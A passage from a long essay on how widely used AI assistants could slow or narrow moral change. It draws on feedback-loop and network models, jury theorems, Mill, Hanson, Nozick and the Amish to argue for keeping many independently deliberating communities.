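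However, this is not lock-in in the sense of Qiu and colleagues. In the paper's example of a sudden shock, a population with strongly influential assistants (*a* = 0.5) still looks trapped when the simulation ends after 120 steps. With the other settings at their defaults, 37% of the gap remains at that point, compared with 6% for *a* = 0.1. But the gap keeps closing, and an appendix gives a proof that the effects of any shock eventually die away, whatever the settings. The assistants delay change but can't stop it, although a delay can still do permanent harm if a society makes an irreversible decision before its values have caught up. The length of the delay is unknown because a step in the model has no fixed length.

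### When institutions follow the people

So far circumstances have changed on their own. In reality people help to make them, through laws, schools and customs. The DeepMind researchers add a number for this, here called *k*, which is the fraction of the gap between a society's norms and its people's average values that institutions close in each step. Outside forces such as new technology push norms forward, and institutions pull them back towards what people currently value. If people trail behind, the norms slow down as well, an effect the researchers call double stagnation. Norms end up moving at this fraction of their original speed:

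1 / (1 + (*k* / *w*) × (1 + *a* / *l*))

The paper gives no real-world value for *k*, so this example uses 0.05, the same as *w*. Without assistants, norms move at 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% of full speed. With *a* and *l* both at 0.1, they move at 1 / (1 + 2) = 33%. The table compares a few other assistants. The lag is for circumstances that change by one unit per step on their own, and the speed is for institutions that follow people with *k* = 0.05.

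| Assistant | Lag (units) | Speed of change in norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50% |
| Weak influence, learns fast (*a* = 0.1, *l* = 0.5) | 24 | 45% |
| Default (*a* = 0.1, *l* = 0.1) | 40 | 33% |
| Strong influence (*a* = 0.4, *l* = 0.1) | 100 | 17% |
| Weak influence, learns very slowly (*a* = 0.1, *l* = 0.01) | 220 | 8% |

The last row is the most striking because that assistant does so much damage with no more influence than the default one. It does this because its picture of the user is so old.

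Stagnation of this kind would be hard to detect, because citizens' values would still fit their institutions fairly well. When institutions follow people, the default assistants leave people only about 13 units behind society's norms instead of 40, because the norms are also moving slowly.

The formula also implies that a society changes more slowly the more closely its institutions follow the people. Read literally, this would make governments that ignore their citizens preferable. Designers should not accept this conclusion, which follows from the model's assumption that outside forces always push norms in the right direction and people only hold them back.

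### How separate groups merge

People also influence each other. In the DeepMind model, each person moves towards the average of their contacts, and Theorem 4.2 concerns the strength of that pull relative to *w*. Suppose there are two groups of equal size in different circumstances, so that values of +1 would suit one and −1 the other. If members ignore the other group, each group ends up with the values that suit it. If the pull from contacts is as strong as learning from experience, with both at 0.05, the groups end up at +0.33 and −0.33. If the pull is ten times stronger, they end up at about +0.05 and −0.05. As the pull grows further, both groups approach the average, which suits neither.

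When the groups differ in size, the average suits the smaller group less. If nine people in ten belong to the +1 group, the average is 0.8, which is 0.2 away from what suits the majority and 1.8 away from what suits the minority.

The theorem assumes that circumstances don't change, so each assistant catches up with its user and stops pulling on their values. All the convergence then comes from contact between people. The indicators of narrowing described earlier therefore need to be interpreted with caution, because regions could grow alike through social media or migration even if nobody used a chatbot. But separate clusters can survive if people ignore those whose values differ too much from their own. The researchers' equations can also represent principles that a company writes into its AI, and these can draw groups together even if they never meet.

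### Where the assumptions are weakest

Qiu and colleagues' model assumes that the question people are considering has a true answer. This is reasonable for questions such as how many fish are in a lake or whether a vaccine is safe. Many moral questions may have no true answer, and even if they do, it is unclear what would count as measuring one. If there is no true answer, the group cannot be wrong in the model's sense, but the rest of the mechanism still applies. People become far surer than their evidence justifies, and new experience stops affecting their views. This harms collective reflection whether or not moral truth exists.

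The basic version also keeps trust constant. An appendix lets trust vary and shows that the group still goes wrong if trust changes slowly and the product stays above 1. So a large enough scandal could break the loop by making people distrust their chatbots. But trust may also rise as the loop runs. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, users trusted a confident model more and repeated its claims more often, and the repeats went back into the model as further reports.

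The weakest assumption in the DeepMind model is that adapting to circumstances is good. The researchers acknowledge this and give the erosion of human rights as an example of a change that people might be right to resist. By the model's measure, a German in 1935 who still believed that Jews were equal citizens was badly adapted, and an assistant that kept reminding them of their old values would count as harmful. The model treats keeping up with change as progress, even if the change is terrible.

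The same problem affects the remedy the researchers propose, which they call adaptive alignment. The assistant's influence would shrink when the user's values were far from what circumstances required, and recover once the user had caught up. The assistant would also learn faster during the change, since otherwise its outdated picture of the user would pull them back as its influence returned. In the researchers' simulation, this frees a user whom a fixed assistant would hold back. But somebody has to measure how far each user is from the "right" values, and the researchers say that real systems would need substitute signals for this. Whoever chose those signals, probably the AI provider, would be deciding which citizens' values were out of date.

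Faster learning alone avoids that difficulty, since the assistant needs to know only what its user values now. But it conflicts with a third model, which Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their model, a society has a larger and a smaller group, each listening mostly to its own members, and a single AI trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back. If the AI updates slowly enough, some mixes of training data bring people closer to the truth than they would get without it, across a range of possible societies, but if it updates too fast, practically no mix does, because the AI keeps absorbing distortions it has just helped spread.

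A provider could try to follow both pieces of advice by letting an assistant's notes on its user change within days while updating the shared model slowly. But an assistant that adapts closely to its user is more likely to repeat the user's views, and the user may mistake this for independent support.

### What a designer can use

The models are more reliable about which changes help than about how much they help. In the fish-counting model, the loop depends on the product of two levels of trust, L1 and L2, so reducing either helps, and halving both cuts the multiplier to a quarter. A provider lowers L1 by giving less weight in training to text its own AI has shaped. Users lower L2 when they know that an answer repeats what other users have said. Both require records of where claims came from.

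The DeepMind model suggests a test that a regulator could run now. Testers would use an assistant for several weeks, tell it they had changed their minds about something important, and measure how long its answers kept reflecting the old view. This would give a rough measure of *l*, and the lag depends heavily on the ratio of *a* to *l*. Even if a regulator cannot reduce an assistant's influence, it may be able to require that the assistant's memory be kept up to date.

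The yearly survey could also ask people how certain they are of a view and what they have seen for themselves that supports it. In the fish-counting model, a group at the threshold still moves toward the truth but is already too sure of itself, so overconfidence can appear before any error does. Certainty that rises while first-hand support stays flat would therefore be an early warning.

The models' threshold of 1 cannot serve as a legal limit, because nobody knows the value of the product for any real AI. A community that changes more slowly than its neighbours is not necessarily locked in, and it may be right. The models also do not predict when lock-in would happen.

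The right remedy depends on which model is closer to the truth. If AI mainly slows changes in people's values, then delaying an irreversible decision is a good remedy, because their values will catch up during the wait. If AI has pushed a society past the point where people's own views, repeated back to them, outweigh evidence, waiting alone will not help, because people grow surer every year and new evidence counts for less. Such a society needs people who formed their views outside this feedback loop.

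## Why keep many independent deliberating communities

A society stuck in a feedback loop needs people whose views come from outside the loop. People are more likely to hold such views, and to voice them, if they belong to deliberating communities of their own. But good ideas travel more slowly between separate communities, and a community can use its separateness to protect a cruel custom.

The case for keeping many independent communities despite the drawbacks comes mostly from social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. People who reach their views independently tend to make different mistakes, which can cancel out. A group that agrees too early may also never try the best option. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people find out which ways of life are good only if somebody lives them. But much of the mathematics behind these arguments assumes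 that questions have correct answers, and moral questions may not.

### Counting sources instead of people

The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely, then a larger group is more likely to choose correctly by majority vote. The chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

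If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, and the number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority. If all 101 instead ask the same AI, which is also right 60% of the time, and vote as it advises, they all vote the same way. The majority is then right only 60% of the time, no better than one person alone.

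Five independent AIs with about twenty followers each improve matters only a little. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five AIs are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

That comes to about 68%. So 101 people with five sources do as well as five people who think for themselves, and adding a million more people with the same five sources would not improve the result.

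Real populations mix followers with independent thinkers. In the table, some of the 101 people follow one source and the rest judge for themselves. Everybody, including the source, is right 60% of the time.

| People following the same source | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 30 | 61% |
| 51 or more | 60% |

When 30 people in a group of 101 follow the same source, the group loses almost all the benefit of its numbers, even though the other 71 still think for themselves. Whenever the source is wrong, all 30 vote wrongly, and the other 71 hardly ever cast the 51 correct votes needed for a majority.

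In a very large population, a mistaken source can decide a vote long before most people follow it. If a sixth of people follow the source and the other five-sixths are right 60% of the time, exactly half the population votes correctly, so any larger following would produce a wrong majority. ChatGPT's weekly users are about one person in seven worldwide, slightly below that threshold, and most of them presumably don't take their moral views from it. The 60% figure is made up, and at 55% the threshold falls to one in eleven.

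Independent sources are useful even when each one is very accurate. If people divide equally among three independent AIs that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. A single AI that is right 90% of the time does as well as a majority vote of about forty independent people who are each right 60% of the time. On questions of fact, this is a serious argument for relying on one AI, and it gets stronger as AI improves. But on moral questions nobody can check whether the AI is right 90% of the time, and a society with one source has little chance of noticing its mistakes.

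### How careful people lose their independence

People can stop being independent without being lazy or gullible. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example in his survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025). A bag holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person in turn privately draws three, then announces a guess after hearing all the earlier guesses. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people ahead of you have all announced "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which at least cancels out your own draw, and the other two announcements tip the evidence slightly further towards red. So you announce "red" as well, and so does everybody after you.

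The group can reach the wrong answer even when all the marbles drawn, taken together, point to the right one, because people share their conclusions but not which marbles they drew. According to Zollman, experiments with real people largely confirm that groups waste information in this way. Some participants ignored the crowd and relied on their own marbles, which gave later participants new information.

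Independence does not help if the shared evidence is misleading. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the jury theorem's two conditions, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. People are never fully independent, because they share schools, newspapers and evidence. One repair is to consider a single question, treat the shared evidence as given, and count only the mistakes that people make separately. But on some questions the shared evidence is misleading, and each person is then more likely to be wrong than right. If 101 independent people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right about 2% of the time.

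The *Jury Theorems* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Condorcet's conclusions controversial and describes rival theorems in which a small group does best or even a huge one can fail. A designer should therefore ignore the 98% figure. It is not needed for the more modest point that a crowd relying on a few sources is little more reliable than those sources together.

### Averages and variety

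Many questions ask for a quantity, and a result that the social scientist Scott Page popularised covers these. In his slides for *Diversity Bonuses* (2016), Page states it as

crowd error = average error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared distance between the group's average guess and the truth. Average error is the mean squared distance between each guess and the truth. Diversity is the mean squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose three communities estimate what percentage of prisoners would reoffend if released early, and the true figure is 20.

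| Guesses | Group average | Average error | Diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 23, 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 14, 23, 56 | 31 | 447 | 326 | 121 |

In the second row, all three communities took their figure from the same AI. Their individual guesses are, on average, slightly closer to the truth than those in the first row, but the average of the three guesses is much further from it, because all three err in the same direction and their errors don't cancel out.

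The third row shows how easily people misuse this theorem. One community has adopted a wild figure, which raises diversity from 26 to 326 but also raises the crowd error from 1 to 121. Romaniega (2023), in a critique of mathematical arguments for diversity, objects to this kind of basic error and stresses that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the formula. Accurate guesses guarantee an accurate average, but varied guesses don't. More diversity reduces the crowd error only if the average individual error rises by less than the diversity does. Since the formula holds for any numbers, it can't be evidence that variety helped in a particular case.

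Taken together, these results favour communities that inform themselves separately and well. They give no reason to create differences for their own sake.

### Agreeing too soon

People often get evidence only about the options they try, so agreeing on one option can stop them from learning about the others. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from over a thousand patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and few investigated it for the next two decades. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. Marshall made himself ill by swallowing the bacteria, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. Palmer's study was careful, and it did so much damage because nearly everyone in the field trusted it.

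Zollman modelled this kind of failure in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), adapting the work of the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everybody knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment they think is better and learns from the results. Using the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so if the new treatment is better but everybody gives up on it, nobody will discover the mistake.

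His opening example has four researchers, A, B, C and D, who put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only C and D try it. It really is better, but by bad luck both get mildly discouraging results, of a kind 1.5 times as likely if the treatment were worse. In the example, C and D both get such results 16% of the time. When all four see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so nobody tries the new treatment again. If D had not heard about C's result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have run another test.

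Zollman then simulated small groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In the ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. In the complete network, everybody sees everything. The ring was slower but more reliable at every size he tried. In reruns of the model with ten researchers, where the new treatment works 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, the success rate was about 97% for the ring and 89% for the complete network. In groups of six, about four times as many people switched treatment after disappointing results when the group was highly connected as when it was sparse. If only one person was still using the new treatment, she was almost three times as likely to give up in the next round in a highly connected group as in a sparse one.

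Bala and Goyal showed that an infinite line of people who each see only their neighbours always finds the better option, but that it can settle on the worse one if a "royal family" whom everybody watches joins the population. Zollman found that the harm came from the number of links, not from having somebody at the centre. A ring with one person in the middle whom everybody watches did worse than the plain ring but better than the complete network, which has no centre. An AI provider that everybody consults looks like a royal family, and a popular AI that summarises everybody's experience for everybody else would also add a very large number of links.

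In 2010 he extended the model and found that stubbornness can have the same effect as isolation, because people with strong initial opinions keep testing the option they favour long enough to learn from it. But when people were both stubborn and poorly connected, the group often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. The benefit comes from transient diversity, in which people hold different views long enough to test the alternatives and then converge on what they have learned.

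### Does the effect survive scrutiny?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and showed that the ring's advantage depends heavily on the tiny difference between 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and to nothing at 52.5%. It also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and the original difference, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the complete network averaged 20 rounds and the ring 1,977.

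Sparse connections therefore help only when the question is hard, meaning that the options are nearly as good as each other, the group is small, or the evidence is thin. As Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor point out, it would be odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They prefer to have some people keep exploring the unpopular option, or to demand more evidence before anyone abandons a theory. In the 2016 draft of their paper, they called cutting links "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they say more mildly that the results should lower confidence that real communities often work this way. In both versions, they accept that transient diversity itself helps in all the models they discuss.

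Later results are more mixed. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) simulated groups in which each person got a single result per round, so evidence was scarce. In groups of up to eight, networks with fewer links did better. In groups of twelve or more, the sparsest networks did badly because good solutions spread too slowly, and the best results over 2,000 rounds came when about 35% of possible links existed. Over 10,000 rounds, the best figure was nearer 20%.

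One study found that, in groups of 48, a very sparsely connected group and a fairly densely connected one had the same average accuracy, about 80%. In the sparse group, roughly 80% of the people were right in a typical run. In the dense group, everybody was right in about three runs out of four, and everybody was wrong in the rest. A society that can correct its mistakes later might reasonably be indifferent between the two. If the choice is hard to reverse, the sparse group is much safer, because it nearly always contains people who have the better answer and can teach the others.

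The results also depend on what people share. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), Assaad simulated ten scientists who collected evidence for 100 rounds and shared what they learned in different ways. Sharing the evidence itself worked best when everyone interpreted it correctly. When the scientists were biased and the evidence was weak, averaging their beliefs worked better because their biases partly cancelled out. Sharing only yes-or-no verdicts generally did worse than not communicating at all. Early mistakes led to wrong verdicts that persuaded other scientists, whose own verdicts outweighed later evidence. The mistakes in the marble example had a similar cause.

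*Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2019) used a model with a different structure and found that diversity was associated with success only under specific conditions. *Better than Best*, by contrast, supports transient diversity. In its model, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own outperformed groups whose members always copied the best one available, because copying the best left everyone stuck on the same solution. This suggests that an AI adviser could help preserve diversity, without removing any links between people, by offering several good options instead of only the one it rates highest.

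Experiments with people give less clear results than simulations. Zollman lists several in which limiting information sometimes improved a group's solutions to hard problems, but Jonard and colleagues consider the experimental evidence mixed.

Moral questions do look like hard cases. The effects of a new family law take decades to appear, and few countries try it at any one time. If most countries also rely on the same three or four AI models, very few groups may be exploring separately, and sparse links help most in the network models when there are few groups. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which network model. The evidence supports keeping different practices in use and sharing full accounts of how they went, but it gives much weaker support to stopping communities from talking to each other.

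### Ways of life as experiments

Mill made a broader case for variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He wanted people to try different ways of life, in "experiments of living", so that others could observe the results and the worth of each way of life could be "proved practically". He argued that people who follow custom only because it is custom never learn whether it suits them, and that a society in which everybody does so cannot improve its customs. He worried that his contemporaries were becoming alike because they read the same things, went to the same places and hoped for the same things.

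Mill's own childhood was an experiment of this kind. His father educated him strictly on the principles of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and can be measured. At twenty Mill fell into a long depression, and he recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poetry. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that this experience gave Mill grounds for rejecting Bentham's view of what makes life good, because it could neither explain his misery nor cure it. If she is right, experience can count against a set of values, at least for the person who tries to live by it.

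Mill's argument for variety concerns ways of life whose results nobody knows yet. One of his first critics, the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, thought he had confused variety with goodness. Stephen wrote in 1873 that a nation where everybody is sober is less varied than one where half the people are habitual drunkards, and is the better nation. He is right that variety has no value of its own here, but people know drunkenness is bad because so many have tried it. Mill's argument also works only if others can see what happened and copy or avoid it, so a community that hides its failures contributes nothing.

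In essays since 2024, the economist Robin Hanson has warned of what he calls cultural drift, in which cultures keep changing, often for the worse, and too little corrects them. The world once had a great many small cultures, he argues, most of them close to famine, disease and war. Those with harmful customs shrank or disappeared, so the survivors were reasonably well adapted without anyone planning it. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of these cultures into a few large ones, and the world's elites come close to sharing a single culture. Wealth and peace have weakened the pressure on these large cultures, and their values change faster than before. Hanson compares this to a market with only a couple of firms, where a bad company culture can last because no rival replaces it. His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries.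 He considers this harmful in the long run and sees few large cultures resisting it.

AI used everywhere would presumably speed up the merging that Hanson describes. One serious objection to his argument, though, is that this kind of selection favours customs that spread, whether or not they are good. Plantation slavery, for example, made slaveholders rich and expanded for centuries. Hanson's strongest answer is that a culture that dies out cannot preserve its good values either, but this shows only that survival is necessary.

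Selection through collapse is also slow and cruel, and people can learn without it. They can leave a community, borrow a neighbour's custom or be persuaded by an argument. British opinion, for example, turned against slavery without Britain collapsing. Most of Hanson's point about variety still holds, because leaving and borrowing both require other communities that do things differently.

It is also unclear how far cultures have merged. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. Hanson could answer that elites have converged while national averages have not. Even so, the study suggests there is still a lot of variety to protect.

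### If moral questions have no correct answers

In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct option as the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. If moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers think, the arithmetic applies as it stands, provided people are better than chance at finding them. If there are no correct answers, "right 60% of the time" has no meaning for a question like whether eating meat is wrong, and neither does the 98%. Page's formula also loses its meaning, because it measures distance from the truth.

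Part of the independence argument still works because most moral disputes include factual ones, such as whether fish feel pain or whether harsh sentences deter crime, and a society that gets these wrong will make choices it would otherwise reject. Independence is also useful even if there is no moral truth. If ten communities drop a custom after separate discussions, that is good evidence that people who think about the custom tend to reject it. But if all ten consulted the same AI, their agreement may show only what that AI tends to say.

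Zollman's model assumes less than the jury theorem does. People in the model look for whatever brings the best results, and Zollman notes that they behave the same way whether they want the true theory or the most effective one, "however effectiveness is defined". So the exploration argument applies to customs and laws as long as people can tell, after trying them, whether things went well.

The model assumes that everybody scores results the same way and that trying an option doesn't change how they score them. Neither assumption holds for values. A community that bans work on its holy day may come to prize quiet above income, while its neighbour prizes income, and each will judge its own experiment a success. They may keep disagreeing however much evidence they gather, and this would not mean that either had failed to learn. They can still discover whether the people who live under a custom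 regret it. The best witnesses are people who have lived both ways, such as converts, migrants and those who left.

Hanson's argument doesn't require moral truth either, since cultures can die out whether or not their values were correct. But without a standard of good and bad, there is no reason to welcome the cultures that survive. The remaining reason to keep many communities is insurance. If a widely shared norm turns out to have consequences that nearly everybody hates, communities that never adopted it will limit the damage and can show the others how to live without it.

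Narrowing the range of values in a society can matter even if no set of values is better than another. People who don't believe in moral truth still care how they came by their values. Few would be content to learn that their views on marriage came from a setting that a company chose for its own convenience. People can also regret their choices, and someone who has never met an alternative is less likely to find out that they would prefer it.

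Separation also has drawbacks. Zollman notes that ways of preserving variety usually delay agreement, and that some make polarisation more likely. If there are no moral truths, the delay brings less benefit and polarisation does just as much harm, so a designer who doubts that moral truths exist should accept less separation than one who believes in them.

Both designers should still count communities in the same way. If the citizens of thirty countries work out their moral views with the same AI model, comparing those countries will reveal far less than comparing thirty independent communities would, even if the countries have different languages, religions and parliaments.

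## Arranging the communities: how separate, how connected, who may leave

Communities need enough separation to reach their own conclusions and enough contact to learn from one another. In the network models described earlier, cutting links protected variety but slowed the spread of good ideas. Communities may be able to avoid some of that trade-off by alternating between thinking separately and comparing results.

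### How much contact

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, put people in groups of three and asked them to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds and could see the length of their last route. Depending on the group, members saw each other's previous routes in every round, in every third round, or never.

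| Sight of the others' routes | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Equally good |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse |

The gap between 48.3% and 44.1% may be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that groups with occasional contact found the shortest route about as often as isolated groups, and that their average route was as good as that of groups with constant contact.

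Contact after a break helped even the person with the best route. Someone else's worse route could contain a correct stretch that the best one lacked, and working apart for two rounds gave people time to find such stretches. People in constant contact had fewer of these to share because their routes had already become similar.

The researchers then added a button that let people reload their own best route. Average routes improved, but people explored less, and groups with occasional contact tried about 29% fewer routes. The success rates of the three arrangements were then almost identical, at 39.1%, 39.3% and 38.1%. An AI assistant that remembers its user's past opinions and starts from them might have a similar effect on a community that wants to rethink its views.

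Other experiments have had mixed results. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe one by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six invented technologies by building on earlier ones. Teams whose members all saw every invention failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Less connected teams were much more likely to reach them, because small subgroups explored different paths and then combined their discoveries. But Wu and O'Connor also cite an experiment in which poorly connected groups generally did worse. They add that a drawback of exploration is that somebody has to live with the inferior options while others learn about them. A common solution in decision theory is to explore a lot at first and less as evidence builds up.

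Suppose twenty towns have to decide whether young children may have AI companions. They could first agree what to record and when to meet. Each town would debate the question, write its own rule without seeing the others' drafts, and live with it for perhaps five years. At the meeting, towns would share full accounts, including complaints and failures, and residents would visit each other. Each town would then revise its rule alone, with no duty to agree with the others. Later periods apart could be shorter if the answers were becoming clearer. The study tested only one schedule, so its ratio of two rounds apart to one together is no guide to how many years a town should wait.

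A puzzle is also very different from a moral question. There was a shortest route through the cities, everybody wanted to find it, and a score appeared within a minute. Bernstein and colleagues expect no benefit from breaks in contact on simple problems, or on problems so irregular that borrowing part of a neighbour's answer doesn't help. Some customs may be irregular in this way. A town that copies its neighbour's weekly day of rest without the religion behind it may close its shops for little benefit.

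Even outside the experiment, where there is no score, people who have worked something out separately probably have more to teach each other than people who have been talking all along. But the experiment offers no evidence that communities with different values will listen to each other when they meet, because its participants were anonymous and had no reason to distrust anyone.

### What a common authority has to do

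Communities that differ need some shared authority, at least to stop the strongest from taking over the rest. The American philosopher Robert Nozick described such an arrangement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People would found whatever communities they liked, under strict religious rule or with all property in common, and nobody could impose their own on others. Nozick doubted that anyone could design the best society by thinking about it. He preferred a filter, in which people try communities and leave or change the ones they dislike. Unlike biological evolution, this filter allows people to revive a rejected arrangement when circumstances change.

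The blogger Scott Alexander made the idea more concrete in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), which imagines like-minded people founding their own colonies on newly discovered islands under a light central government. MacAskill calls his version a morally exploratory world. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* he groups it with the other two and says its core idea is that free individual choice leads the best societies to win out over time.

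| Duty | Nozick | Alexander | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing conquest | Stops communities from seizing each other's people or property, and settles disputes | Runs a joint army, and also limits pollution and unwanted broadcasts between islands | Limits the dominance of any one country, but treats world government as a danger too |
| Guaranteeing exit | Enforces the right to leave, but leaves open what a leaver owes | Gives anyone who asks free passage, and punishes coercion severely | Favours fairly free migration |
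| Protecting children | Says they must somehow learn of the alternatives | Requires a class for every child on the other islands and how to leave | Has no special rule, and relies on free speech to spread ideas |

Nozick saw a weakness in his filter. It is fair to tell newcomers not to join a community they dislike, but much less fair to tell people to leave one where they have friends and have spent most of their lives. His remedy is a contract, signed on joining, that entitles members to compensation if the community changes its character. He would also let adults bind themselves permanently, and even sell themselves into slavery. A designer who wants to keep choices open should instead make the right to leave impossible to sign away.

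Alexander's central government has the opposite weakness, because an authority strong enough to rescue a child from any island is also strong enough to rule every island. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* notes that MacAskill lists a world government among the possible causes of lock-in. Nozick leaves the question of who controls the authority to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. One practical answer is to divide the work among separate bodies, so that the one that helps people leave has no say over schools or armies, and none of them writes the communities' own rules.

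Some critics reject the idea of testing social systems in separate communities. MacAskill has suggested charter cities, which have different laws from the surrounding country, as a way to find out which social system works best. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) objects to using cities where people live as laboratories. Such experiments may also teach little. According to Rethink Priorities' *Intervention Report Charter Cities*, the closest existing equivalents are special economic zones, which on average don't seem to grow faster than their host countries. Some do, but no particular policy seems to explain why. If researchers can't tell which rules produce growth, which is easy to measure, they will struggle to tell which rules produce good values.

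Schliesser, writing at Crooked Timber, makes a different objection to MacAskill, that preserving many values does not guarantee tolerance for communities that are closed-minded or wary of moral experiments. Nozick and Alexander handle this better because both let a community be as closed as its members like, provided they can leave. This also answers part of Quillette's complaint, because the communities most worth protecting may be existing ones that no planner designed.

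### How the Amish decide about a new device

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group living mainly in the United States, form church districts of perhaps 20 to 40 families, small enough for members to worship in each other's homes. Baptised members promise to follow the *Ordnung*, mostly unwritten rules on dress, conduct and technology.

A farmer or workshop owner usually starts using a new device before there is any rule about it, and the neighbours watch. If it causes concern, the district's ministers discuss it and may ask the owner to put it away for the time being. Twice a year, before communion, the members meet to go over the *Ordnung*, and each is expected to say whether they agree with it. Communion requires the district to be at peace, so a serious quarrel can postpone it.

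Amish communities judge a device more by what it would do to family life, visiting and dependence on outsiders than by whether it works. In about 1910, Amish leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, ruled against telephones in the home. Later they accepted shared telephones in sheds, where a family could call a vet but not chat all evening. Many districts refuse mains electricity but accept batteries, and let members ride in cars but not own them. Districts differ, so each can see how a neighbour's choice turned out. Ministers also preach in other districts with similar rules, which keeps the districts in touch. The districts are not fully independent, because bishops in a large settlement consult each other and try to agree.

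A designer could copy this procedure's trial before the decision, its fixed date for review, and its option of accepting part of a technology. The procedure also relies on heavy pressure to conform. A baptised member who breaks the rules and won't repent faces excommunication and shunning.

American law has protected this way of life, within limits. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), three fathers refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade, though Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The state fined them $5 each, but the Supreme Court sided with them on grounds of religious freedom. It found that one or two more years of school would do little for children already learning farm and household work, and would seriously endanger the Amish way of life.

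In *Yoder*, the Court relied on the three centuries of Amish history and said that few other groups could make such a case. It also ruled out secular claims, giving the example of Henry David Thoreau, whose rejection of the values of his time was philosophical and not religious. In 2025, in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, the Court used *Yoder* to support parents who objected on religious grounds to storybooks in Maryland schools, so the precedent now reaches well beyond the Amish. But a new, secular town that wanted to raise its children without AI could not rely on it. Religion also does not excuse the Amish from every common duty. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Court required an Amish employer to pay social security taxes.

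Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's and had hardly heard from the children, only one of whom had testified about her own views. He thought a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut should have a say before a parent closed off that future. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* similarly argues that children whose parents neglect their education may be unable to live anywhere else, and so lose the freedom Nozick's framework was meant to give them.

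### Separate communities, same AI

Alexander's islands may keep out foreign television, but a chatbot is harder to notice because people consult it in private and it answers in their own language. A community could ban every outside broadcast and still draft its rules with the same AI model as its neighbours. The Amish procedure would reveal this only if somebody asked where the drafts came from.

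One response is to give each community its own AI, or at least its own settings. *Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes that communities write "value profiles", machine-readable statements of what they care about and the rights and duties they recognise. Users choose which profiles apply in a given situation, and AI applications must follow them within limits set by human rights and the law. A profile might require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. Members who disagree can copy the profile, change it and form a new community, which makes leaving very easy.

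Nobody has tested the proposal, and Mayer names several dangers, including "value-silos" and the advantage that large, rich communities would have over small ones. The proposal also doesn't secure independence. If twelve towns each write a profile for the same company's model, the model still fills in whatever the profiles omit, so the towns share one source on those matters. Mayer acknowledges using Google's Gemini to help structure the argument, which illustrates how easily one model can influence many plans for variety.

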